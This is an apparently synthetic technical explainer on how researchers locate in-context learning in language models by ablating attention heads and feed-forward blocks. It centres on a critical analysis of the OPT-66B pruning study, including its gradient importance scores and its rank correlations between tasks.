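# Locating in-context learning in a language model by removing attention heads and feed-forward layers

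## What it means to remove part of a language model

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have since tried to locate the ability inside such models. One way is to disable part of the network, run the same prompts again and see how much worse the answers get.

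### A task given by examples

A one-line prompt can demonstrate in-context learning. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", which a capable model continues with "quack". The prompt contains no instruction to name animal sounds, but the two solved pairs show the task. Without them, "ducks →" could be continued in many ways.

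A few-shot prompt contains a small number of solved examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. These senses of the terms go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. Its few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, while its zero-shot prompts still included an instruction in plain language. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints a translation example from the paper. The zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French:" followed by "cheese =>", and the few-shot version adds pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" between the two.

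A model can often do a fair part of a task without examples. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, so the examples added only about seven points. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training, and they used the term "in-context learning" for both.

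### How a transformer layer works

The models in these experiments are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In OPT-66B, the 66-billion-parameter model that Bansal and colleagues studied, each vector contains 9,216 numbers. Each layer changes these vectors by adding to them, using two kinds of parts called attention heads and feed-forward networks.

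An attention head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the transformed result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero (in OPT), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector. Only heads move information between tokens, so in the prompt about ducks, information about "bark" or "roar" must pass through a head to reach the final arrow.

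Write $z^{\ell}$ for a token's vector as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_h^{\ell}$ for the vector that head $h$ adds, and $f^{\ell}$ for the feed-forward block. With $H$ heads, the layer computes

$$t^{\ell} = z^{\ell} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_h^{\ell}, \qquad z^{\ell+1} = t^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(t^{\ell}).$$

(Both $a$ and $f$ include a rescaling of their input, known as layer normalisation.)

Textbooks usually describe the heads' results as stacked end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to adding up a separate term for each head, because the matrix can be cut into one block per head. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's original vector plus everything that heads and feed-forward blocks have added up to that depth. Every later part of the model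 takes its input from this stream.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can remove one component by overwriting its term and letting the rest of the model run. Later layers then receive a different stream and compute different things from it, so the measured effect of a removal includes all the resulting changes in those layers.

The parts also differ greatly in size. OPT-66B has 64 layers, each with 72 heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 4,608 heads and 64 blocks. The heads together hold 21.7 billion parameters and the blocks 43.4 billion. One block is therefore about 144 times as large as one head, so removing a block is a very different intervention from removing a head.

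### What to put in place of the missing output

Ablation means disabling a part during a run by replacing its output. Pruning means permanently removing parts or weights, usually in order of an importance score, which estimates how much a task's performance depends on the part. The simplest such score is accuracy with the part minus accuracy without it. Replacing a part's output with zero has the same effect as pruning the part. Bansal and colleagues set a head's output to zero, so the head's own matrices and its share of the output matrix no longer affect the model's output and can be removed.

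Zero is only one possible replacement. Suppose a head adds a vector of three numbers to the stream, instead of 9,216, and that it produces (4, 2, −1) on one prompt, (4, −2, 1) on a second and (4, 0, 3) on a third. Its average is (4, 0, 1). Suppose also that the rest of the stream at that point is (1, 1, 1) on the first prompt.

| Ablation on the first prompt | The head adds | The stream becomes |
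|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, −1) | (5, 3, 0) |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 0, 1) | (5, 1, 2) |
| Resample, from the second prompt | (4, −2, 1) | (5, −1, 2) |

The leading 4 is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information about the prompt, but later layers were trained with it there. Zero ablation removes both the 4 and the part that varies, while mean ablation removes only the variation, as described in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025). Many researchers therefore consider zero ablation harsher. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant part can give later, relevant parts an input unlike any they normally get.

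A drawback of using the mean is that the head may never produce that output, as with (4, 0, 1) in the example. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) relays the argument that zeros and means both push a model too far from states it could really be in. This argument favors resampling, which replaces the output with a real one from another prompt. However, a resampled output carries information about the wrong prompt.

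The choice of replacement strongly affects how important a part appears. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the part's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by passing false or incoherent information to later layers. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and counted any damage beyond that as spoofing. They tested the small model GPT-2 on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or feed-forward block, the least possible damage was 11.1% of the damage caused by zeros, 17.7% of that caused by resampling and 33.0% of that caused by means. By this measure, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the damage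 from replacing a typical part with zeros.

That is a large correction, but it may not apply equally to every component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared three replacements on components that make large contributions to a prediction, and the share of predictions that changed differed by no more than seven percentage points. The two findings are compatible if the replacement matters most for components that contribute little, where deletion has a small effect and spoofing can make up more of the measured total. A ranking of all the heads in a model would then be least reliable near the bottom, where pruning begins.

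Researchers do not agree on what should replace the output of a removed component. Bansal and colleagues used zeros. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used each head's average output over unrelated English text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used each head's average output over their own set of tasks and reported that other ablation methods led to the same findings. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeros because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

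### Three ways to measure in-context learning

The most direct measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains solved examples. Crosbie and Shutova gave Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ten examples of SUBJ, a task that asks whether a sentence contains personal opinions or feelings. The model got 74.7% right.

ICL benefit is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy on the same task. On SUBJ, the model scored 74.7% with examples. Without them it scored 52.6%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so the benefit was 22.1 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the same model scored 79.6% with ten examples and 77.8% with none, a benefit of 1.8 points. BoolQ is much less useful for locating in-context learning, even though few-shot accuracy is higher there, because a model could lose the ability entirely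 and still score close to 78%.

The ICL benefit can also mislead. When Crosbie and Shutova ablated a random 3% of the heads as a control, BoolQ accuracy fell to 70.5% without examples and 75.6% with ten. Because accuracy fell more without examples, the benefit rose from 1.8 points to 5.1 even though the model had become worse in both settings. A change in the benefit is therefore hard to interpret without checking how each accuracy changed.

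Token-loss difference, which requires no task, is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the average loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats, which means that the right token gets roughly one and a half times the probability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a difference of about 0.4 nats in trained models of many sizes with more than one layer.

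The sign of this measure differs between papers. Olsson and colleagues define their "in-context learning score" as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so the same example scores −0.4 and more negative values are better. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction so that higher is better, and they proposed the name "token-loss difference" to distinguish the measure from few-shot learning.

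A model can predict the 500th token better simply because a surname has appeared earlier in the text, which requires no worked examples. Olsson and colleagues knew that they were choosing between two conceptions of in-context learning, and assumed that the general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. But their score stayed roughly constant across model sizes, whereas Brown and colleagues had found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often widens as models grow, so the score and the gap are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

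### What follows from a drop

If ablating a head lowers ten-shot accuracy from 75% to 60%, that is evidence that the intact model used the head on prompts of that kind. The evidence is stronger if removing other heads does less harm, since any removal reduces the model's capacity somewhat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) build this comparison into their measure of necessity. They remove the chosen parts and, separately, a random set with the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks, then divide the difference between the two resulting accuracies by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 80% intact, 72% after the random removal and 40% after the chosen one, the necessity is (72 − 40) / 80 = 0.4.

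A part of a model can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two toy circuits in which a part C takes input from parts A and B and produces the output. In the first circuit, C needs both inputs, so removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, and neither is sufficient alone. In the second, either input is enough, so removing just one changes nothing. Removing parts one at a time therefore finds A and B in the first circuit but misses both in the second.

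If performance doesn't drop when a part is removed, that is weak evidence that the part is idle. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this mathematically for an idealised model in which several parts carry the same information. Real models also show self-repair, in which later parts change their contribution and make up for some of the loss.

A drop also doesn't show that the part serves only the task in question. A head could be necessary for naming animal sounds because it is necessary for reading English. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks and five models. For each task, they found the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most, then ablated either that set or the sets belonging to the other tasks. The parts they found were mostly necessary for the other tasks too. Ablating a task's own set did only 0.7 points more damage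 on average than ablating the others' sets when the parts were selected with one method, and 5.4 points more with a second method.

A drop in performance also does not show whether other parts of the model could do the same work, or already do some of it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept an ablation result as an effect of that intervention on the prompts tested, but "not yet a unique localisation". Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that disabling one mechanism, as they do in their own experiments, cannot even in principle show that it is the only one.

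To test whether a few parts are sufficient, one does the opposite, keeping those parts and removing the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* does this for single predictions, zeroing all other components at the position in question. Its components are much smaller than whole heads and blocks. In one model, eight components out of 46,080 were enough to produce the same token. When the search for a sufficient set failed, it had collected 489 components on average without producing the token, so which components are kept matters more than how many.

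Large-scale pruning is a rougher experiment of the same kind. If a model keeps its accuracy after most of its heads are removed, the remaining heads and the feed-forward blocks are together sufficient for that accuracy. The removed heads may still have contributed in the intact model, like A in the circuit where B alone is enough.

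## Removing attention heads from OPT-66B

In December 2022 Bansal and colleagues reported that removing about 70% of OPT-66B's attention heads had little effect on its accuracy. They took their procedure from experiments on much smaller models for translation and text classification. There, the number of heads that could be removed depended heavily on whether researchers removed them individually or together, and on whether they retrained the model afterwards.

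### Pruning translation models and BERT

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) worked mainly with an English-to-French translation model that had 16 heads in each attention layer, and with BERT, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first tested each model with a single head's output set to zero, restoring that head before moving on to the next. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence in the translation model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of those improved the translations.

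Such a model still could not run on only a handful of heads. Michel and colleagues next ranked all the heads by an estimate of their importance and removed them cumulatively, 10% at a time. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm and BERT about 40%, but performance fell sharply beyond those points. Versions of BERT trained for other tasks tolerated more, up to 60% for sentiment classification. The likely reason is that the heads are redundant, which removing one at a time does not reveal.

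Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads from an English-to-Russian translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate with a value between 0 and 1, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, lowered BLEU by 0.15. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the full model scored about 30. On film subtitles, where the sentences are shorter, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25.

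However, the encoder's weights kept changing while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues saw functions move from one head to another during pruning, so that some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. An encoder can apparently learn to work with ten heads, but that is weak evidence of how many the original encoder used. Michel and colleagues did not change the weights, so their experiment is the better test of a model as it stands. Bansal's group also removed heads without retraining.

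### Fourteen tasks and 4,608 heads

Bansal and colleagues published their study at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, in July 2023. When they ran their experiments, OPT-66B was the largest model of its type with public weights. They tested it on 14 tasks. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA consist mostly of school science questions, while HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande test common sense. The other eight, including BoolQ, come from SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The model attempted each task with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt, which the testing software picked at random.

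The study measured accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, the code released with the study, Amazon's *llm interpret*, computes the model's probability for each offered answer and counts a success if the correct one has the highest probability. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when a removal makes the correct answer less probable. For example, if the correct answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while the next most probable answer stays at 0.2, the loss rises by 0.69 nats but accuracy doesn't change.

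Removing each attention head in turn and measuring the drop in accuracy, on 14 tasks and in three prompt settings, would have taken 193,536 evaluations of OPT-66B, each over a whole set of questions. Bansal and colleagues did this for the 64 feed-forward blocks, which took 2,688 evaluations. For the heads, they needed a way to estimate the effect of a removal without performing it.

### Estimating a removal from the gradient

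Let $A$ be a head's output at one token. In OPT-66B this is a vector of 128 numbers, taken before the output matrix acts on it. Let $L$ be the loss on the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The gradient $\partial L/\partial A$ is a vector of the same length as $A$. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding entry of $A$ rises. For a small change $\Delta$ in the head's output,

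$$L(A + \Delta) \approx L(A) + \Delta \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}.$$

Setting the output to zero amounts to choosing $\Delta = -A$, which gives

$$L(0) - L(A) \approx -A \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}.$$

The importance score drops the sign and averages over the data:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|.$$

Michel and colleagues derive the same formula slightly differently. They multiply the head's output by a variable that equals 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal, and they take the rate at which the loss changes as the variable starts to move from 1. The method is attractive because it needs little computation. One backward pass, as used in training, gives the gradients for every head at once, so a single forward and backward pass over a dataset yields all 4,608 scores.

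If a head's output has only two numbers, $A = (2, -1)$, and the gradient is $(-0.3, 0.1)$, their product is $2 \times (-0.3) + (-1) \times 0.1 = -0.7$, and the head's score is 0.7. Removing the head would raise the loss by an estimated 0.7 nats, which would roughly halve the probability of the correct answer.

If the signs of the gradient are reversed, to $(0.3, -0.1)$, the product becomes $+0.7$, and by the same estimate the loss would fall by 0.7 nats without the head. The head is harmful on this prompt, but its score is again 0.7. A low score therefore means that removing the head should change the loss little in either direction, and a procedure that removes the lowest-scoring heads first will keep harmful heads along with helpful ones.

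Michel and colleagues still found the absolute value crucial because, without it, large positive and negative contributions from different examples cancel out. Amazon's released code takes the absolute value even earlier, at each token of the prompt. A head that contributes $+0.7$ at one token and $-0.7$ at another has an estimated net effect of zero on that prompt, but its average score per token is 0.7. The ranking therefore measures how strongly a head's output affects the answer at individual tokens, which can differ considerably from the net effect of removing the head.

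A more basic weakness is that the estimate extrapolates along a straight line from the intact model, but setting an output to zero is a large change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one head alone gives the right answer a lead of 6 nats, in proportion to the head's output. The loss is then $\ln(1 + e^{-6})$, or about 0.002. The formula predicts that removing the head would raise the loss by 0.015. Removing it would actually leave the two answers equally likely, with a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the true rise is more than 45 times the estimate. When a model gives one answer nearly all the probability, small changes to the head's output barely affect the loss, so the gradient is close to zero even if the answer depends entirely on that head.

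In the one comparison available, Michel and colleagues pruned heads from their models either by the gradient score or by the measured effect of removing each head on its own, and the gradient score gave better results. This is a little surprising, because the score only approximates the effect of removing a head. Perhaps removing a single head often changes so few answers that many heads look the same by accuracy, even though their effects on the loss differ slightly.

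### The removal curves

For each task and each number of examples, Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads by score, giving 42 rankings. For each ranking, they set the outputs of the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, about 461, to zero and measured accuracy on the task. They then removed the next 10% and measured again, continuing up to 90% without recomputing the scores.

Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads (3,226) were gone, which left an average of about 22 per layer instead of 72. Accuracy on most individual tasks was also fairly stable until a large share of the heads was gone.

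The heads with high scores clustered in the middle layers, both on average and within single tasks. This finding depends on treating scores from different layers as comparable. Michel and colleagues had divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer, which would have flattened most of the difference between layers. Amazon's scoring function omits this step. The omission is defensible, since the score estimates a change in loss, which is measured in nats for every layer. But the straight-line estimate is probably worse for early heads, whose output passes through many more layers before it reaches the answer, so some of the clustering could come from the method.

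The code also divides the last layer's totals by the number of answer tokens, but every other layer's totals by the number of all tokens, which is much larger. This moves the last layer's heads up the ranking, but there are only 72 of them, so the effect on the removal curves should be small.

Bansal and colleagues plot the results for the 42 separate rankings as curves. They print exact averages for a simpler procedure, in which all 14 tasks share one ranking for each number of examples, based on scores averaged across the tasks. Average accuracy in per cent was as follows:

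| Heads removed | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 20% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 40% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 50% | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| 60% | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70% | 53 | 50 | 53 |

With the shared ranking, performance stays nearly flat until 60% of the heads are removed, when it is down one or two points. Removing the next 10% lowers it by another three to six. The figure of 70% therefore somewhat overstates how many heads can be removed with little loss, unless each task gets its own ranking.

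The drop from removing 70% of the heads is also larger than it looks, because a model can get many of these questions right by guessing among a few options. When Bansal's group removed half of the feed-forward blocks as well, average accuracy levelled off between 35% and 40%, which is a reasonable estimate of what guessing alone would score. If the baseline is 37% instead of zero, removing 70% of the heads loses about a fifth of the model's performance with no examples, a third with one example, and a quarter with five.

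Bansal and colleagues report that 70% of the heads contain about 15.7 billion parameters, as does Amazon's summary for general readers, but this is slightly too high. Each head has $4 \times 9{,}216 \times 128$ weights, or about 4.7 million, which agrees with the total of 21.7 billion for all the heads. Seventy per cent of that total is 15.2 billion, while 15.7 billion would be 72%. The difference is unimportant. It matters more that 15.2 billion is only 23% of the whole model, so after losing 70% of its heads, OPT-66B still has more than three quarters of its parameters, including every feed-forward block.

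### Tasks with little to lose

On two tasks, WSC and CB, accuracy without examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed. The model has to identify what a pronoun refers to in WSC and judge whether a statement follows from a short text in CB. Some heads may have been interfering with these tasks, though the gains could also have more mundane explanations.

In *OPT*, the paper that introduced the model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) used only 56 questions for CB and 104 for WSC. Each CB answer changes the accuracy by 1.8 points. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 6.7 points for CB and 4.9 for WSC. If Bansal's group used sets of the same size, a gain of several points could easily be due to chance.

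Zhang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on WSC and BoolQ stayed close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. They suspected that small shifts in probability were dominating the results. Pruning could then raise a score without making the model better at the task. Suppose a pronoun test has 100 questions, and the correct answer to 60 of them is "no". A model that answers at random gets about 50 right. If removing some components makes it always answer "no", it gets 60 right, even though it is no better at working out what the pronouns refer to.

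Bansal and colleagues call the two gains "oddities" and draw no conclusions from them, but the same problem affects the flat curves, which they rely on heavily. If the intact model does no better than guessing on a task, its accuracy will stay roughly level whichever heads are removed. MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, may be such a case, since accuracy was low for both the full model and the pruned ones. Zhang and colleagues found that performance on BoolQ, CB, WSC and RTE did not improve consistently with model size. Together with MultiRC, these make up five of the 14 tasks in the average. Tasks on which the full model was accurate, such as HellaSwag and ReCoRD, are much better evidence that the removed heads were dispensable.

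### The gain from examples

The most serious objection concerns what the curves measure. Bansal and colleagues define in-context learning as performing a task from "a few (or zero)" examples in the prompt. Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, which presents the study to general readers, also describes learning from a few or "sometimes even zero" examples. With zero examples, though, the model can learn the task only from the wording of the question, and it answers with what it acquired in training. Accuracy in that setting is a useful baseline for in-context learning, but it is odd to count it as an instance.

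Few-shot accuracy includes the same baseline. The ICL benefit is the accuracy that the examples add, which can be calculated roughly from the averages in the table. In the intact model, one example does not raise accuracy, while five examples raise it from 57% to 59%, a benefit of about two points. The benefit of five examples falls to one point with half of the heads removed and to zero with 70% removed.

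These differences are too small to support a conclusion, since each accuracy is rounded and each difference could be off by nearly a point. Taken at face value, they would mean that the examples' whole benefit had disappeared at the point where the study finds in-context learning nearly intact. A more cautious reading is that the examples helped OPT-66B so little on these tasks, on average, that losing the benefit would hardly have changed the curves. An average of two points may also hide some tasks on which examples help a lot and others on which they hurt.

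The subtraction has another problem, because Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each number of examples. The model that answered five-example prompts with 70% of its heads removed was therefore a different pruned model from the one that answered prompts without examples. A clean test would run one pruned model on both kinds of prompt, preferably on tasks where examples make a large difference, as they did for Crosbie and Shutova on SUBJ.

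Like the accuracy curves, the gradient score does not separate heads that use the examples in the prompt from heads that help the model generally. It responds to anything that affects the loss on the correct answer, so a head that helps the model read English scores well whether or not the prompt contains examples. The rankings give some support for this. The average correlation was 0.41 between rankings for one and five examples and 0.37 between rankings for zero and five, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. If the score mainly picked out heads that use the examples, the gap would probably be much wider.

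With five examples in the prompt, 40% of OPT-66B's attention heads and all of its feed-forward blocks are enough to keep average accuracy within two points of the full model's. Very little of that accuracy seems to come from the examples on these tasks, so it is safest to describe this as a result about few-shot accuracy rather than in-context learning.

### Whether more heads could go

Bansal and colleagues note that their procedure was a simple greedy one, which removes the heads that look least important at each step without planning ahead. They cite later pruning research in which such methods understated how much a model can lose. This happens because heads can be redundant. If two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one of them, each gets a low score in the intact model because the other can make up for its absence. The procedure is then likely to remove both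 early, and the model loses the information. Recomputing the scores after removing the first head would raise the second head's score enough to keep it.

Each step removed 461 heads from OPT-66B without rescoring the remaining ones, so the model probably lost some pairs of this kind. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), which introduces a later method for studying heads, is motivated by the same problem, that the role of one component depends on the others.

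A small theoretical model gives an idea of what better pruning might find. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a model with many heads learns a task with a known number of hidden features. Greedy pruning could then remove nearly all the heads beyond one per feature without a significant loss. After each removal, the experiment scaled up the remaining output to keep its overall strength, a correction that Bansal's group did not describe using. No one knows how many features a task like HellaSwag has, so this result can't be used to estimate how many heads OPT-66B needs. It does illustrate why a model with more heads than its task requires could lose many of them with little effect.

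The 60% or 70% is therefore better understood as a lower limit on the share of heads that can be removed. For the same reason, there may be many sufficient sets of heads besides the one left at the end of the plateau, and some might be smaller.

### Separate data and random order

If the head scores and the accuracies came from the same questions, the ranking would look better than it is, because it would favour heads that happen to help on those questions. Michel and colleagues estimated their scores on training data or on earlier test sets. Bansal's group do not state which data they used for theirs. In Amazon's code, the task template loads the training data by default, which suggests that scoring and testing used separate data, although individual tasks can override this. An overlap would matter most for a set as small as CB, but it could hardly explain a plateau across 14 tasks.

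A larger gap is that Bansal and colleagues do not report what happens when the same numbers of heads are removed in random order. Without that comparison, a flat curve could mean that the score identifies a minority of heads on which the model depends. It could also mean that almost any 40% of the heads would be enough, in which case the experiment shows a great deal of redundancy but does not locate in-context learning.

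Michel and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in a small German-to-English translation model, at different stages of its training. Very early in training, translation quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their scores, so the heads were all about equally important. From the tenth pass through the training data onwards, some heads had become unimportant, and the model could lose up to 40% of its heads while keeping 85% to 90% of its translation quality. A fully trained model like OPT-66B presumably resembles the later stage.

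Crosbie and Shutova's control experiment also suggests that the ranking mattered, although it used a different model and a different replacement for the removed heads. Removing a random 3% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's score on BoolQ without examples by about seven points, so removing a random 60% would probably have harmed OPT-66B's performance. The closest thing to a direct check in the OPT-66B study is a set of runs in which Bansal's group pruned the model for one task using the ranking from another.

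## Whether different tasks need the same heads in OPT-66B

If in-context learning depends on one group of attention heads, a model pruned to suit one task should still perform well on others. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 42 rankings of OPT-66B's heads, one for each of 14 tasks with each of zero, one and five examples. They measured how closely the rankings agreed, then used rankings from some tasks to prune the model for others. They concluded that the tasks share a subset of heads, which Amazon Science calls "responsible for in-context learning".

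### Correlations between the rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between head $i$'s positions in two rankings of $n$ heads, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. Suppose four heads rank in the same order for two tasks, except that the lowest two are swapped. Those two heads each differ by one position, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

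Fourteen tasks make 91 pairs. Every pair correlated positively in all three prompt settings:

| Correlation between tasks | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 91 pairs | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Highest pair | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Lowest pair | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ReCoRD and COPA | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| ReCoRD and Winogrande | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant at the 1% level, but with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of about 0.04 would be significant.

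For comparison, Bansal and colleagues found average correlations of 0.37 to 0.41 between rankings for the same task with different numbers of examples. Rankings for the same task were therefore only slightly more alike than rankings for different tasks.

This could mean that the tasks have most of their important heads in common, or that the rankings are noisy. Telling which would require measuring how consistent a ranking is, for example by scoring the heads separately on two halves of one task's questions. If the halves correlated at only 0.4, an average of 0.36 between tasks would be close to the maximum possible, whereas a correlation of 0.95 between halves would mean that most of the ranking is specific to the task. The study does not include this comparison.

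### A low correlation with a high overlap

ReCoRD is the outlier in the table. Without examples in the prompt, its ranking of heads has a correlation of only 0.13 with COPA's and with Winogrande's. In ReCoRD, the model reads a long passage and fills in a missing name in a sentence about it. In COPA, it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and in Winogrande, it picks one of two ways to fill a blank in a sentence.

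Bansal and colleagues took the top 30% of heads for each task, about 1,382 heads. ReCoRD's group shared 71% of its heads with COPA's group and 76% with Winogrande's. Unrelated rankings would share 30% on average.

These figures fit together poorly, as a short calculation shows. Give the lowest head position 0 and the highest position 1. The top 30% of heads then have an average position of 0.85 and the others 0.35, a difference of 0.5. Let $s$ be the fraction of the top group that two tasks share, and suppose that the order inside the top group and inside the rest is random. The covariance between the two rankings is $0.5^2 \times (0.3s - 0.3^2)$, and each ranking has a variance of $1/12$, so

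$$\rho = \frac{0.25\,(0.3s - 0.09)}{1/12} = 0.9\,(s - 0.3).$$

An overlap of 71% gives a correlation of 0.37, and 76% gives 0.41. A correlation of 0.13 would normally correspond to an overlap of only 44%. Both published figures can be right only if the tasks rank the heads in partly opposite orders within these groups.

The shared ranking, which averages the scores of all 14 tasks, has a similar problem. A task's scores should correlate more strongly with an average that includes them than with the scores of another single task. If 14 sets of scores on a common scale correlate at about 0.36 with each other, each should correlate at roughly 0.6 with their average. With five examples, the reported correlations with the shared ranking range from only 0.26 to 0.43. HellaSwag's ranking correlates more strongly with PIQA's (0.40) than with the shared ranking (0.35).

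The script that Amazon released for these plots sorts the heads by score for each task and correlates the two lists of head numbers, place by place, instead of calculating the correlation defined above. In the example with four heads, the lists might be 1, 4, 2, 3 and 4, 1, 2, 3, starting from the lowest score. They differ only in the order of the bottom two heads, so Spearman's correlation is 0.8. The script would compare 1 with 4 in the first place and 4 with 1 in the second, and return −0.8. The code numbers the heads layer by layer, so its result depends heavily on whether the heads at the same place in the two lists come from nearby layers.

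Checking whether this accounts for the mismatch would require the original scores. The correlations between tasks, high or low, are weak evidence about whether tasks share heads until someone recalculates them. The release contains no script for the correlations between different numbers of examples, so it is unclear whether those have the same problem.

A count of shared heads doesn't depend on how the code numbers them, which makes the 71% and 76% better evidence. But some of that overlap could come from depth alone, since the high-scoring heads cluster in the middle layers for every task. As an extreme case, suppose each task's top 1,382 heads all lay in the same 32 of the 64 layers and were otherwise chosen at random. Any two tasks would then share about 60% of them. The real clustering is presumably looser, but the overlap to expect from depth alone is still probably well above 30%.

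### Pruning with another task's ranking

For COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD, Bansal and colleagues pruned heads using four rankings per task: the task's own, the shared one, and those of the tasks whose rankings correlated most and least with its own. For both COPA and Winogrande, the least correlated task was ReCoRD. The plots show accuracy with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the heads removed.

Without examples in the prompt, removing up to 50% of the heads hardly changed accuracy on any of the three tasks, whichever of the four rankings set the order of removal. With 70% removed in the order of ReCoRD's ranking, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande had fallen sharply. The fall could have begun anywhere between 50% and 70%.

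Bansal and colleagues take this result and the overlap as a sign that the heads important for ReCoRD are important for COPA and Winogrande too. The overlap supports that reading, but the sharp fall suggests that COPA and Winogrande also need some heads that rank low for ReCoRD. After 70% of the heads are removed, only ReCoRD's top 30% remain, and these lack 29% of COPA's own top heads (about 400) and 24% of Winogrande's (about 330).

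The same result partly makes up for the lack of a test that removes heads in random order. Two pruned models with the same number of heads performed very differently on the same questions, so it matters which heads remain when 70% are removed. There is no such contrast at 50% removal, either because all four rankings may keep the same essential heads or because almost any half of the heads may be enough.

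With one example in the prompt, the fall under ReCoRD's ranking was less steep, and with five it disappeared. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as the important heads converging across tasks. This is the comparison's most interesting result for in-context learning, because it is what one would expect if the examples brought a common mechanism into use. However, the result comes from two tasks, and the average correlation between tasks barely changed with the number of examples.

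The convergence might also come from the layout of the prompts. In Amazon's code, a BoolQ prompt with five examples contains the word "Answer:" six times, and each of the first five is followed by "yes" or "no". A head that makes both words more probable after the sixth "Answer:" reduces the loss on the correct answer, so it gets a high importance score. Heads that recognize the form of the answer could therefore rank higher for many tasks without helping the model choose between the options.

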